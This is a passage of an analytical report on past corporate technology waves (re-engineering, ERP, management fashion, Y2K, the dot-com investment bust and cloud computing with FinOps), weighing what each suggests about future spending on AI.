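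The best-known claim about re-engineering is that 70% of projects failed, but the evidence for it is weak. According to strategy+business, a series of studies established that 70% or more of initiatives "had actually made things worse", but the article names none of the studies. The Lean Enterprise Institute says that 70% or more "failed or made things worse", which is a much looser standard. Suppose that 100 companies try to halve their processing costs. Twenty succeed, 50 save less than half, and 30 end up with higher costs. A report could then say either that 80% failed or that 30% made things worse. Because Hammer had promised dramatic gains, many companies could miss their goals and still be better off.

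Companies kept re-engineering after its founders apologised. The 60% in the Harris survey had started projects between about 1994 and 1996, during the worst of the criticism. Some years later, Champy and Weger wrote that re-engineering had gone from fad to flop and then rebounded, with about 61% of companies using it. Both worked for a consulting firm that stood to gain from a revival. The surveys also asked different questions, so the similar percentages don't prove that use was steady, but they make it doubtful that companies abandoned re-engineering when its reputation fell.

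### ERP software

Hammer had advised companies to record each piece of information once and make it available to everyone who needed it. ERP suppliers sold software that did this. When a salesperson entered an order, the system could update the production plan and stock records, check the customer's credit and issue the invoice. The German company SAP was the largest supplier.

ERP also forced companies to redesign their processes, whether or not they called it re-engineering. *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning* (Hitt, Wu and Zhou, 2002) explains that a firm had to change several departments at once and adapt its procedures to the software. The chief executive of Allied Waste, which abandoned its SAP project, complained that SAP expected customers to change their business "to go with the way the software works". Unlike Ford, which had designed its own payment process, an ERP customer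 largely accepted the processes its supplier had designed.

By 1998 suppliers were earning $17.2 billion a year from ERP licences and maintenance, and forecasters expected $24.3 billion in 2000. More than 60% of multinational companies had installed an ERP system. Some wanted to replace old software before the Year 2000 deadline, so re-engineering did not cause all of this demand.

A typical installation cost about $15 million in total and took 21 months. Benefits began after 31 months on average. Licences were only a small part of the cost:

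| Part of a typical ERP project | Share of cost | Amount in a $15 million project |
|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 60% | $9.0 million |
| Software licences | 16% | $2.4 million |
| Hardware | 14% | $2.1 million |
| Training and other internal staff costs | 10% | $1.5 million |

By one estimate that Hitt and colleagues cite, at least 90% of these ERP projects finished late or over budget. The chocolate maker Hershey partly blamed a late installation when it missed its expected earnings by 10%. FoxMeyer, a $7 billion company, claimed in court that SAP was one of the reasons for its bankruptcy. These stories were at least as alarming as those about re-engineering, but ERP sales kept growing.

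### Whether ERP paid

Hitt and colleagues used SAP's own record of every American licence for its main ERP product from 1986 to 1998. They matched it to the accounts of listed companies and compared about 350 adopters with firms that had not bought from SAP. Adopters produced 2.3% to 4.2% more from the same labour and capital, depending on how the researchers measured output. Among large companies with data on computer use, the advantage was 1.7% to 2.7% after allowing for how much computing equipment they had. Investors also valued adopters more highly, by about 13% in the full sample but only 2.7% among the large companies.

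Better-run companies may simply have been more likely to buy ERP. To reduce this problem, the researchers followed adopters over time and compared each stage of the project with the one before:

| Measure | Change during installation | Further change on completion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity, using sales minus materials | +3.6% | −4.7% | −1.1% |
| Productivity, using total output | +2.4% | −1.7% | +0.7% |
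| Stock market value relative to assets | +6.3% | +1.6% | +7.9% |

Neither productivity total is distinguishable from zero. The gain in market value is statistically significant, and Hitt and colleagues take it as a sign that investors expected benefits later. Investors can be wrong, and the data end in 1998, when few companies had been using a finished system for long. SAP supplied the data, and one of the researchers was his university's liaison with the company. The study supports the claim that ERP did not ruin the average buyer, but it can't establish that ERP paid for itself.

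The researchers also report that firms using more parts of the system did better, but their results only partly support this. On the first measure of productivity, companies that installed only the core manufacturing and finance software were no more productive than non-adopters, while those that added human resources software were about 8% more productive. But the small group with a single module, or an unusual pair, had the largest advantage, at 9%.

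The apparent results of an ERP project depended heavily on when a company measured them. A board that reviewed the project soon after completion would have seen productivity falling after two years of heavy spending. A 12-month deadline for results would usually have passed before the installation was finished.

### The theory of management fashion

In the herding models, managers watch one another. *Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996) adds the people who make a living from new techniques: consulting firms, management gurus, business schools and the business press. These groups persuade managers that a technique is the latest advance.

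Abrahamson traces the demand for such techniques to shareholders, employees and others, who expect managers to use the most efficient means to important ends and to keep improving those means. Managers often can't tell which technique is most efficient, so they use one that others believe in rather than risk losing the support of the people they depend on. But a technique that everyone has used for years no longer looks like progress. Managers therefore have a reason to replace it even if it works, and consultants and gurus compete to supply the next one.

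A fashionable technique can still be useful. Abrahamson stresses that managers also adopt techniques to deal with real economic and technical problems, and that they can learn from these techniques. He also warns that a rise and fall in popularity does not prove that a technique was a fashion. A regulator might have required it and later dropped the requirement, or the problem it solved might have gone away.

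His main example is quality circles, groups of workers who meet to discuss how to improve the product. The number of articles about them in a business database grew rapidly in the early 1980s, peaked in 1983 and was back at its original level by 1986. Use of quality circles also rose and fell sharply. Nearly a third of American organisations with more than 500 employees reported adopting them between 1980 and 1982, and one estimate for the Fortune 500 was 90%. A later survey found that more than 80% of the Fortune 500 companies that had adopted them in the 1980s had abandoned them by 1987. The last two figures come from different surveys, but together they imply that roughly 450 of the 500 companies started quality circles and fewer than 90 still had them.

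Abrahamson and Fairchild (1999), in *Management Fashion*, returned to quality circles to test the theory. They found that the rise and fall in the technique's popularity depended on when different groups of promoters started and stopped pushing it. Writing about quality circles was emotional and enthusiastic during the upswing and more reasoned and qualified during the downswing, so most of the sober analysis appeared after companies had begun to abandon the technique.

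A fashion can also return. Abrahamson counted three separate swings in articles about employee share ownership between 1914 and 1986.

### What companies and executives gained from following fashion

Managers have more reason to follow a fashion if it brings rewards regardless of results. In *What Bandwagons Bring*, Staw and Epstein (2000) looked for such rewards among 100 of the largest American industrial companies. They counted press articles that linked each company with quality programmes, teamwork or employee empowerment, all popular in the early 1990s. They also used another research team's interviews to identify 36 companies that had seriously introduced total quality management, a company-wide programme for improving quality.

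Over three to five years, neither measure had a significant effect on profitability, but reputation improved. In *Fortune* magazine's survey of executives and financial analysts, companies with a total quality programme scored about 0.35 points higher in 1995 than their earlier reputation, profits and size would predict. The average score was 6.67, and the difference was two-fifths of a standard deviation, a moderate effect. Press coverage raised a company's reputation even after the researchers allowed for whether the company had introduced the programme.

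Chief executives of companies associated with these techniques also received higher salaries and bonuses, though not more long-term pay such as share options. Boards, which set that pay, seem to have rewarded chief executives for being up to date without waiting for evidence that the techniques raised profits. Staw and Epstein could not tell whether executives adopted the techniques to get higher pay.

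Pressure to conform may matter more for late adopters. Staw and Epstein cite earlier research in which technical need predicted who adopted an innovation first, but predicted adoption less well as the innovation spread. They also describe a study by Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), which found that American hospitals that used total quality management in the same way as other hospitals received better ratings from a national accreditation body. A hospital could therefore gain approval by copying the standard programme, even if a different version would have suited it better.

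Technology fashions brought similar rewards but had a different effect on performance. *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* (Wang, 2010) studied 109 Fortune 500 companies between 1994 and 2003 and eight technologies, including re-engineering and ERP. When press articles linking a company with a rising technology increased by 1%, its reputation score rose by 0.52% the following year and its chief executive's pay by 0.27%. The link with reputation held even if the company had not invested in the technology.

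For each $1 million that a company invested, the chief executive's pay rose by about $45,000 the next year, regardless of the company's performance. Wang also reports that reputation rose by 0.66 points per $1 million, on a scale from 1 to 10. That rate can't hold for large investments, because a $15 million ERP project would add almost ten points. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size.

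Companies that invested more than their peers in fashionable technology performed worse the next year but better by the third year. Press coverage alone had no effect on performance. Wang adds that most of the eight technologies became part of ordinary work at the companies that adopted them after the publicity ended. Companies that engaged with a technology after its peak in the press gained no reputation from it, so those that kept paying for it presumably had another reason.

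### Whether the slogan predicted the spending

In a separate article, Wang argues that the popularity of a technology concept in public discussion increases adoption of the technology. One might therefore expect spending to fall once people stop talking about the concept, and that would have been a good forecast for quality circles. The number of articles about them was back at its original level in 1986, and most large adopters had given up the practice by 1987.

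Someone who read the apologies of re-engineering's founders in 1995 and predicted a slump in ERP, the software that companies used to redesign their processes, would have been wrong. The ERP market was worth $17.2 billion in 1998, and the forecast for 2000 implied further growth of about 19% a year. These totals don't follow the same firms over time, so they can't establish whether early customers kept spending.

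ERP probably outlasted quality circles because it was harder to give up. A company could end its quality circles by cancelling a meeting. To drop ERP, it needed another way to take orders, pay suppliers and close its accounts, and it could not recover the 60% of the project cost that had gone to consultants. Even a disappointed customer therefore had good reason to keep paying for maintenance.

An AI assistant that employees open occasionally is easy to cancel, while an agent that reads every insurance claim would be harder to remove. But an AI customer that pays by usage may have invested far less upfront than an ERP customer had, and can often switch to a cheaper model without rebuilding the process. AI suppliers may therefore lose disappointed customers more easily than ERP suppliers did.

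## The Year 2000 deadline and the e-business rush, 1996 to 2004

Some companies that bought ERP systems in the late 1990s did so because their old software could fail on 1 January 2000. Many also feared that new internet firms would overtake them. Between 1995 and 2000, American businesses raised their annual spending on computers, software and other information equipment by 78%. This spending fell by 14% over the next two years and passed its old peak in 2006. Spending on computers alone did not pass its old peak until 2012. Many of the telecoms firms that had expanded fastest did not survive.

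### A deadline backed by law

Programmers had for decades stored years as two digits to save memory. In 2000, a program working out the age of a debt from 1999 would subtract 99 from 00 and get minus 99 years. Boards dealing with this fault, known as Y2K, had a fixed date after which they would find out whether the repairs had worked. AI mandates usually have no such date.

Directors also had legal reasons to pay attention. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, reminded listed companies that anti-fraud rules covered their disclosures about Y2K. A 1998 law limited the liability of companies that shared information in good faith, and a 1999 law discouraged frivolous lawsuits. The committee also wrote hundreds of letters to companies and public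 bodies, which by its own assessment helped shift attention to Y2K from technical staff to top management. The legal pressure had limits, however. In its earlier report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), the committee complained of "extreme reluctance to disclose" in some key sectors.

Although the Year 2000 problem was a real fault with a fixed deadline, economists expected some companies to copy their rivals. In *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, a report for the Department of Commerce, Brown and Campbell (1999) reasoned that firms in competitive markets would spend enough to avoid large losses and accept some failures. In markets with a few large firms, which could pass their costs on to customers, companies would try to find out what competitors were doing and copy it defensively. Regulated firms would try to fix everything. Brown and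 Campbell did not test these predictions, but the one about copying resembles a result of the European experiment on AI, in which firms planned to invest more after learning that their peers had invested.

### What Y2K cost and how it changed the timing of purchases

Nobody agreed on how to count the cost. Many organisations used a rule of one dollar per line of computer code, under which a company with 50 million lines would budget $50 million however few of them contained dates. The Senate committee collected these estimates:

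| Source of the estimate | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Commerce | About $100 billion | – |
| IDC, a research firm | $134 billion | $320 billion |
| Gartner | $150–225 billion | – |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | – | $500 billion |

Brown and Campbell estimate that American spending on the Year 2000 problem peaked at about $30 billion a year in 1998 and 1999. The Senate committee found that companies took a large share of this money from their existing technology budgets, so not all of it was additional spending.

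Some of the spending was on purchases that companies would otherwise have made later. Suppose that a firm replaces a quarter of its computers each year for $1 million. To be safe, it replaces half of them in 1999 and none in 2000, then goes back to a quarter in 2001. Its spending rises to $2 million, falls to nothing, and returns to $1 million. It then stays at half the 1999 level, even though the firm has as many computers as ever. A change in timing can therefore look like a loss of demand to anyone who compares spending after a deadline with spending in the final year before it.

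The deadline also delayed some purchases. Late in 1999, many companies stopped installing new systems to avoid disrupting those they had just tested, and IBM reported slower deployment of its more complex machines. Forecasters expected these shifts to roughly cancel out. In a May 1999 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, 37 forecasters predicted, on average, that Y2K would add 0.3% to American output in 1999 and subtract 0.3% in 2000.

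### What a ".com" name was worth

No deadline or regulator required businesses to respond to the internet firms they feared. *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment* (Doms, 2004), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, describes a belief among businesses that they had to invest heavily in technology to be part of a "new economy". The stock market and forecasts of huge online sales encouraged that belief.

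*A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) found that when companies took an internet-style name, such as one ending in ".com", their shares gained about 74 percentage points more than investors would normally have expected over the ten days around the announcement. The gain was similar whatever the company's actual involvement with the internet. It showed no sign of fading afterwards, though the paper was published in 2001 and could not have followed the shares for long.

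*What's in a name.com?* (Lee, 2001) also found that share prices rose after a name change, but by significantly more when the company announced other strategic moves at the same time. Investors may therefore have paid some attention to substance, although Cooper and colleagues found little sign of it.

Companies that followed management fashions earned a better reputation over several years, whereas those that added ".com" to their names were rewarded by investors within days, without first having to invest in technology. A reward that large gives a board a strong reason to announce an internet strategy, but no reason to spend much on carrying it out. The name-change studies show how strong this incentive was, but they did not measure technology spending, so they cannot show how much of the investment boom it caused.

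### The boom, the fall and the recovery

Nominal technology investment is the dollars that businesses spend. Real investment adjusts for changes in price and quality, so it tracks how much equipment and software they get. In an example from Doms, a business spends 10% less on computers in a year when prices fall by 20%, so it gets 12.5% more computing (0.90 / 0.80 = 1.125).

Between 1995 and 2000, investment in computers, software and communications equipment grew by an average of 14% a year in nominal terms and 24% in real terms. Real growth was about five times that of other equipment. The table below shows how this investment changed after its peak in 2000.

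| Category | Low point, nominal | Passed its 2000 level, nominal | Low point, real | Passed its 2000 level, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | −23% in 2002 | 2012, then lastingly from 2017 | No annual fall | Kept growing |
| Software | −10% at the end of 2001 | 2003 | −9% at the end of 2001 | 2003 |
| Communications equipment | −29% at the end of 2002 | Still 18% below at the end of 2003 | −24% at the end of 2002 | Still 11% below at the end of 2003 |
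| All information equipment and software | −14% in 2002 | 2006 | −3% in 2002 | 2003 |

The computer figures come from two Bureau of Economic Analysis tables, *Private fixed investment* and *Real private fixed investment, chained quantity index*. Nominal spending on computers fell from $103.2 billion in 2000 to $79.7 billion in 2002. The totals in the last row come from *Private fixed investment in information processing equipment and software* and the matching series for real growth, both from DBnomics, which republishes official data. Total nominal spending fell from $450.6 billion to $389.3 billion over the same two years. The rows for software and communications equipment combine the yearly growth rates that Doms published in 2004.

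The gap between nominal and real spending is widest for computers. American businesses spent almost exactly as much on computers in 2012 as in 2000, but the money bought about three times as much computing. The amount of computing power they bought grew almost every year over that period, without lasting growth in what they paid computer makers. As token prices fall, AI suppliers could also see usage grow without a lasting increase in revenue.

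Early figures made the recovery look much stronger than it was. In the data Doms had in 2004, nominal computer investment at the end of 2003 was 4% above its level at the end of 2000. In the agency's current figures, it was 23% below the 2000 level in 2003 and still 18% below in 2004. Doms compared year-end levels, while the current figures are annual totals, but that difference is too small to explain the gap. Most of the gap must come from later revisions. The software and communications rows rely on the same early data, so they may also be unreliable.

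Technology managers gave a gloomier picture than those early statistics. An AMR Research survey of more than 100 decision-makers at Fortune 500 companies, described in the trade publication IT World Canada, put growth in technology spending in 2003 at 0.22%. *IT Spending Still Sluggish as '03 Draws to a Close* (Gaudin, 2003) reported that a Gartner index stood at 81 in November, where 100 meant that companies had spent what they had budgeted. The revised national total rose by only 2% in 2003, which is closer to the managers' picture than the 15.5% increase that Doms reported.

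### Why spending fell

Lower prices made the fall in dollar spending larger, but they can't explain why it began. In 2001 businesses invested 16.6% less in nominal terms and 10.7% less in real terms, and a 6.6% drop in prices accounts for the difference. Prices had fallen slightly faster during the boom, by 7.8% a year on average, but spending soared because businesses responded to cheaper equipment by buying much more of it.

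Doms used a Federal Reserve model to estimate how much investment falling prices and other economic conditions should have produced. Its main ingredient is the user cost of capital, the cost of having a piece of equipment for a year:

user cost = price × (interest rate + depreciation − change in price)

If the interest rate is 5%, depreciation is 10% and computer prices fall by 20% a year, owning a $1,000 computer for a year costs $1,000 × (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.20) = $350. A year later, an identical new computer sells for $800 and costs $280 a year to own, so firms want more of them. The model tracked investment closely until 1998. In 1999 it predicted growth of 14.7%, but investment grew by 20.5%. In 2001 it predicted a rise of 7.9%, but investment fell by 7.8%. Something other than prices must account for both gaps.

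Y2K can explain only a small part of the boom and bust in business investment. Doms estimates that in 1998 it accounted for $4.8 billion of the $140 billion that businesses spent on software and $3.2 billion of the $165 billion they spent on hardware. Nearly three-quarters of Y2K spending went to other things, much of it presumably to finding and testing faulty code. These estimates may miss systems that companies bought only partly because of Y2K, as some ERP customers did. But even if the true amount were three times as high, it would be only about 8% of software and hardware spending. Kliesen (2003), in *Was Y2K behind the business investment boom and bust?*, also concludes that the size and timing of Y2K spending make it an unlikely cause.

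McCarthy's *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us* (2004), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives Y2K a larger role, together with the internet boom. Computers and software contributed 5.1 percentage points to the growth of investment in equipment and software in 1999, but only 2.6 in 2000, when the deadline had passed and internet shares were falling. This timing is consistent with both causes, but it doesn't show how much each contributed, and McCarthy doesn't estimate how much companies spent on Y2K. Early purchases for Y2K probably help explain the slowdown in 2000, when total technology investment was still growing, more than they help explain the collapse in 2001.

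The failure of internet start-ups seems to have mattered somewhat more. Venture capital investment outside health care rose from nearly $18 billion in 1998 to nearly $98 billion in 2000. Doms assumed that start-ups spent 5% of this money on technology, which would mean they accounted for about 7.5% of the $55 billion fall in technology investment between 2000 and 2002. A second estimate, based on employment in similar industries, is 13%. The 5% figure is a guess based on telecoms firms' budgets. Internet start-ups could easily have spent a larger share on servers, and if they spent 20% on technology, the first estimate would rise to about 30%.

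Telecoms companies account for the largest identified part of the fall. Listed telecoms companies raised their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then cut it to $49 billion in 2002. They had built for demand that did not arrive. The head of one network company said that internet traffic would double every three or four months, an 8- to 16-fold increase each year, when it was probably doubling once a year. McCarthy calculates that the telephone industry's investment in 2000 made sense only if the industry expected real profits to grow by about 9% to 10% a year, compared with 3.5% earlier.

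Doms estimates that telecoms companies caused more than two-thirds of the fall in technology spending in 2001 and nearly all of the further fall in 2002. This assumes that they cut capital spending by 20% in 2001. Company accounts showed a 25% cut and government data showed only 7%, but Doms found that telecoms companies accounted for a disproportionate share of the fall under a wide range of assumptions.

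Telecoms companies bought equipment to sell network services to others. They invested based on forecasts of demand, much as AI developers now commit money to data centres ahead of demand, and their spending fell the most steeply. If Doms is roughly right, other businesses, which were under pressure to keep up with the internet, made less than a third of the cuts in 2001.

Other industries had overspent too, though less dramatically. McCarthy compared 54 industries and found that those with the highest investment rates in the late 1990s generally cut them most in 2001. He couldn't tell whether they already had more equipment than they needed or had lowered their expectations of growth. Doms doubts that most firms wasted their money, because output per hour worked grew by 3.1% a year between 1995 and 2003, compared with 1.4% in the two decades before. These findings are compatible, because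 a company can benefit from its computers even if it bought two years' worth at once.

Businesses had recently bought new machines and could also wait longer before replacing them. The minimum memory needed to run Microsoft Office rose from 2 megabytes in 1994 to 64 in 2000, which pushed companies to replace computers early. Software demands then seem to have grown more slowly, and by one account a quarter of personal computers were still running Windows 98 when Doms wrote. Doms considers this explanation plausible but could not measure it.

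The 2001 recession worsened the investment bust but was also partly a result of it. Equipment spending began to fall in mid-2000, before the recession, and stayed weak afterwards. The St. Louis Fed's *Waiting for the Investment Boom?* (2003) reports that total real business investment had continued to fall, at 2.2% a year, since the recession probably ended in late 2001. In the first year of a typical recovery, it grows by slightly more than 8%.

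### Suppliers and projects that did not survive

The recovery in total spending came too late for many suppliers. The telecoms companies WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt. Many local telephone companies that had entered the market after a 1996 law opened it to competition also failed, and the group's capital spending fell by nearly 80% in two years. Among internet retailers, Pets.com and Furniture.com failed, but eBay survived.

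Young software suppliers struggled even when customers' spending held steady. AMR Research found that budgets were flat in 2003, which meant that large companies could maintain existing projects but had almost no money for new ones. Suppliers that depended on selling new licences could not live on maintenance fees as companies with established customers could. AI suppliers that charge by usage don't need a new licence sale each time a customer expands its use, but an AI start-up seeking its first contract would face much the same problem if AI budgets stopped growing.

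A forecaster in 2000 could have been right that demand would last and still have greatly overestimated spending. Total business spending on information equipment and software grew by about 12% a year between 1995 and 2000. Extending that trend would have given a forecast of nearly $900 billion for 2006. Businesses spent $478 billion that year, a new record, and did not reach $900 billion until 2021. These national totals can't show whether the businesses that bought in 1999 were the ones that brought spending back to its peak.

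## The move to cloud computing, 2010 to 2024

With cloud computing, a business rents processing power and storage over the internet and pays for what it uses, so it can cut its bill within days. Businesses that bought computers in the late 1990s could save money only by delaying their next purchase. Of the earlier technology drives, the move to the cloud is therefore the most similar to AI sold by usage. Many cloud customers cut back in 2022 and 2023. Annual growth at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, fell from 37% to 12% in five quarters, although its sales were still higher than a year earlier.

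### The American government's "Cloud First" policy

Vivek Kundra, the federal government's chief information officer, issued a cloud mandate in December 2010. His *25 Point Implementation Plan to Reform Federal Information Technology Management* (Kundra, 2010) required agencies to default to the cloud whenever a secure, reliable and cost-effective option existed. Each agency had to name three "must move" services within three months, move one of them within 12 months and the other two within 18, and retire the systems they replaced.

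Kundra's main example was "Cash for Clunkers", a 2009 scheme that paid people to trade in old cars. The government expected 250,000 transactions and ran the scheme from an ordinary data centre. Demand overwhelmed the system within three days, and stabilising it took more than a month. By contrast, a video company that used the cloud went from 50 rented machines to 4,000 in three days when its users increased from 25,000 to more than 250,000.

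The government also hoped to save money. In *Federal Cloud Computing Strategy*, Kundra (2011) estimated that agencies typically used less than 30% of their server capacity and that cloud servers could run at 60% to 70%. Work that takes 100 servers at 30% of capacity would take about 46 at 65%. Kundra considered $20 billion of the government's $80 billion in annual technology spending suitable for the cloud.

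Agencies largely met the targets that were easy to count. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed seven of them in 2012. All seven had moved one service by December 2011, and five expected to move all three by the June 2012 deadline. But GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2014) found that the same agencies were spending only 2% of their technology budgets on the cloud, up from 1% two years earlier. They had not considered it for about 67% of their investments, mostly because these were old systems they planned to review only when replacing them.

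GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2019) covered 16 agencies, which had assessed 84% of their planned investments and expected only 11% to use the cloud in the 2019 budget year. On the government's public dashboard, the cloud's share of technology spending stayed at about 3% from 2015 to 2017, but in a more detailed breakdown that GAO requested, cloud spending rose from $296 million to $1.38 billion. Even without the Defense Department, which had no figure for 2015, spending quadrupled. Agencies disagreed about which costs to count, and the Justice Department found it hard to track a bill that changed with usage. Both sets of figures are far below the quarter of spending that Kundra had thought could move.

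Agencies also kept increasing their cloud spending without knowing how much it saved. By 2014 they had reported savings of $96 million, from only 22 of 101 cloud services. Officials said some of the other services were meant to improve quality, and others did something new, which cost more. By 2019, 13 of the 16 agencies had reported savings of $291 million, but according to GAO's *Is the Cloud Saving the Government Money* (2019), agencies had no savings data for 84% of the cloud investments it reviewed. GAO wanted the White House's Office of Management and Budget to require such data, but an official there said in March 2024 that the office did not intend to.

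In June 2019 the Office of Management and Budget's *Federal Cloud Computing Strategy* replaced "Cloud First" with "Cloud Smart". According to *From Cloud First to Cloud Smart*, agencies compare their options under the new policy by need, cost and security risk. This loosened the mandate but didn't end it, because the government still wanted agencies to adopt the cloud faster. GAO's spending figures stop before the change, though agencies had already planned to spend $3.3 billion in 2018 and the years after.

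### Capital One's move

Capital One, one of the largest American banks, adopted a similar rule in 2012, when it decided to build everything new in the cloud. Capital One's *Doing the hard things first* (2021) describes a commitment that ran "from the CEO to the associates just out of school". The bank had left all eight of its data centres by November 2020, according to AWS's *Capital One’s Tech Transformation Enables Improved Agility and Innovation* (2020). SiliconANGLE's *Capital One closes all data centers, relies on AWS on-demand infrastructure* (2020) reports that the move took eight years and continued despite a data breach that affected 106 million customers.

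A federal agency could meet its first deadlines by moving three services, but Capital One had to move everything before it could close its data centres. Anne Johnston, who oversaw the bank's cloud costs, said in IT Brew's *Capital One cloud chronicles* (2023) that leaving the data centres had been the priority. She advised other companies to redesign their software for the cloud if they had time.

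Capital One mainly credits the cloud with making it faster. Its engineers went from releasing software monthly or quarterly to several times a day. AWS claims that the time needed to set up a development environment fell from three months to minutes, but Capital One says it fell from months to weeks. The bank also lists lower costs as a benefit but gives no figure.

Capital One's cloud spending has depended much less on its chief executive's enthusiasm since the bank closed its data centres. If a new chief executive disliked the cloud, the bank would have to build or rent other capacity to run its accounts and payments before it could leave.

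### How engineers came to control the bill

Before the cloud, engineers had to request a server, and the finance department approved a purchase order before anyone spent money. With the cloud, engineers can start a machine themselves, and the finance department may not learn of it until the invoice arrives. If each machine cost 50 cents an hour, the daily bill of the video company in Kundra's example would have risen from $600 to $48,000 when it went from 50 machines to 4,000. The company had gained ten times as many users, but a programming error that started the same number of machines would have cost just as much.

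O'Reilly's *What Is FinOps?*, a chapter from a book on managing cloud costs, uses an invented manager called Finn to describe the problem. He notices more and more cloud invoices without purchase orders but trusts the procedures that work for his company's 8,000 servers. The next quarter, cloud spending doubles. Finn is a composite of stories told by people in such jobs, so his case doesn't show how common the problem was.

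Companies responded by setting up teams to manage cloud costs, a practice now known as FinOps. It began around 2012 at early cloud customers such as Adobe and Intuit, and had reached BP and Sainsbury's by 2017. Storment and Fuller (2023) explain in *Cloud FinOps, 2nd Edition* that the cloud moves spending decisions from purchasing departments to engineers and product teams. A FinOps team therefore gives engineers up-to-date figures on what their software costs and negotiates discounts centrally. Capital One's team also uses machine learning to spot unusual spending before it grows.

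According to O'Reilly, companies most often start FinOps after costs get out of control and an executive orders a halt to cloud growth. A company can therefore tell its engineers to use the cloud and later tell them to stop expanding their use of it, without intending to leave.

FinOps teams don't always cut spending. At the mapping company HERE Technologies, one team was far over budget because its software ran 9 billion small cloud tasks a month. The head of FinOps asked whether the product needed to be accurate to the millisecond. It did, so the company could then consider how much to charge customers for that accuracy. FinOps teams often compare a bill with a business measure, such as the number of orders. If a company's cloud bill rises from $1 million to $1.5 million while its orders double, the cost per order falls by 25%.

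### The slowdown of 2022 and 2023

AWS sales grew by 37% in the first quarter of 2022 (Amazon, 2022). Growth fell to 20% by the fourth quarter (Amazon, 2023), then to 16% in the first quarter of 2023 and 12% in the second, according to Amazon's results for those quarters. It later recovered to 19% at the end of 2024 (Amazon, 2025) and 24% a year later (Amazon, 2026).

| Quarter | AWS sales | Growth from a year earlier | Increase in dollars |
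|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2022 | $18.4 billion | 37% | $4.9 billion |
| Second quarter of 2022 | $19.7 billion | 33% | $4.9 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2022 | $21.4 billion | 20% | $3.6 billion |
| First quarter of 2023 | $21.4 billion | 16% | $2.9 billion |
| Second quarter of 2023 | $22.1 billion | 12% | $2.4 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2023 | $24.2 billion | 13% | $2.8 billion |
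| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $28.8 billion | 19% | $4.6 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $35.6 billion | 24% | $6.8 billion |

The row for the end of 2023 is a calculation from the growth that Amazon reported a year later.

The increase in AWS's sales also halved in dollars, so this slowdown can't be explained by percentage growth tending to fall as a company gets bigger. Sales in the second quarter of 2023 were 16% lower than the $26.3 billion AWS would have reached if it had kept growing at 33%.

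AWS's sales alone can't show whether customers were cutting back or moving to competitors such as Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud, but other evidence suggests that many were cutting back. In a statement quoted in Geeky Gadgets' *Amazon 2023 first quarter results announced* (2023), Amazon's chief executive referred to "companies spending more cautiously" and said AWS was helping customers save money. *State of FinOps ’24* (2024), a survey by the FinOps Foundation, the trade body for cloud cost managers, found that economic pressure in 2023 had made reducing waste and managing discounts the managers' top priority for the first time.

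The slowdown hurt Amazon even though sales kept rising. Between the second quarters of 2022 and 2023, AWS's sales grew by 12% but its operating costs grew by 20%, so its operating profit fell by 6%, from $5.7 billion to $5.4 billion. A supplier that has built capacity for 33% growth can be in difficulty if sales grow by only 12%. AI suppliers with large computing commitments face the same risk.

Total cloud spending did not pause for even a year, so it does not meet the test for a temporary wave. But AWS's totals don't follow the same customers over time. The cuts also came a decade after many cloud mandates began and were caused by economic pressure, so they are only indirect evidence of what customers do when a mandate ends.

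### What customers cut and why the savings ran out

Cloud customers call these cuts "optimisation". The easiest cut was switching off idle machines. A company that leaves 100 test machines running all year at 50 cents an hour each pays $438,000. If its engineers need them for only 40 hours a week, switching them off the rest of the time cuts the bill to $104,000. Companies could also move work to smaller machines, or to cheaper hardware that did the same job.

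Committed-use discounts lower the price for customers that promise to buy a certain amount, whether or not they use it. With a 30% discount, committing to a machine for a year saves money only if the company would otherwise run it more than 70% of the time, so it makes sense to remove idle machines before committing. These discounts also make a metered bill more like a seat licence, because the customer cannot cut the committed part until the contract ends.

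Most of these savings lower the bill once. Suppose a company spends $10 million on the cloud and its use grows by 20% a year. If it cuts 30% of the cost in the second year, it pays $8.4 million instead of $12 million, and its supplier's revenue from it falls by 16%. In the third year the bill rises by 20% to $10.1 million, although the company is just as careful as before. When many customers do this at about the same time, a supplier's growth drops sharply and then recovers, even if their need for computing grows at the same rate throughout.

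FinOps Foundation's *State of FinOps 2026* (2026) supports this explanation. One of the 1,192 respondents wrote that they had dealt with the "big rocks" of waste and now faced many small savings that took more effort. Another had made 97% of the savings their software identified and left the rest for business reasons. Both were experienced cost managers, however, and reducing waste was still the most common priority in the survey. In Digital IT News' *Flexera Releases the 2026 State of the Cloud Report*, 85% of organisations still called managing cloud spending a major challenge, though Flexera sells software for managing it.

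Demand for AI probably helped growth recover, along with the end of the easy savings. Cloud suppliers sell computing for AI, and respondents to the FinOps Foundation's 2026 survey planned to invest more in AI through the cloud. AWS's 24% growth at the end of 2025 therefore includes some demand from the same AI mandates that the history of cloud adoption is supposed to help predict. The sales figures don't separate this demand from ordinary cloud use.

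### The cost of leaving

A customer is "locked in" when switching suppliers would cost more than it would save. Kundra mentioned this danger in his 2010 plan, noting that experts had named the difficulty of moving software and data between systems as a major barrier to using the cloud. A company that builds its software around one supplier's databases and security controls may have to rewrite it to use another's.

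Capital One's eight-year move from its own data centres to the cloud gives some idea of the effort involved, although moving between two clouds could be easier, particularly if a company has already modernised its software. A company that spends $5 million a year on cloud services would save $1 million a year by switching to a rival that charges 20% less. If the move cost $4 million, the company would need four years to recover the money, and its current supplier could match the lower price in the meantime.

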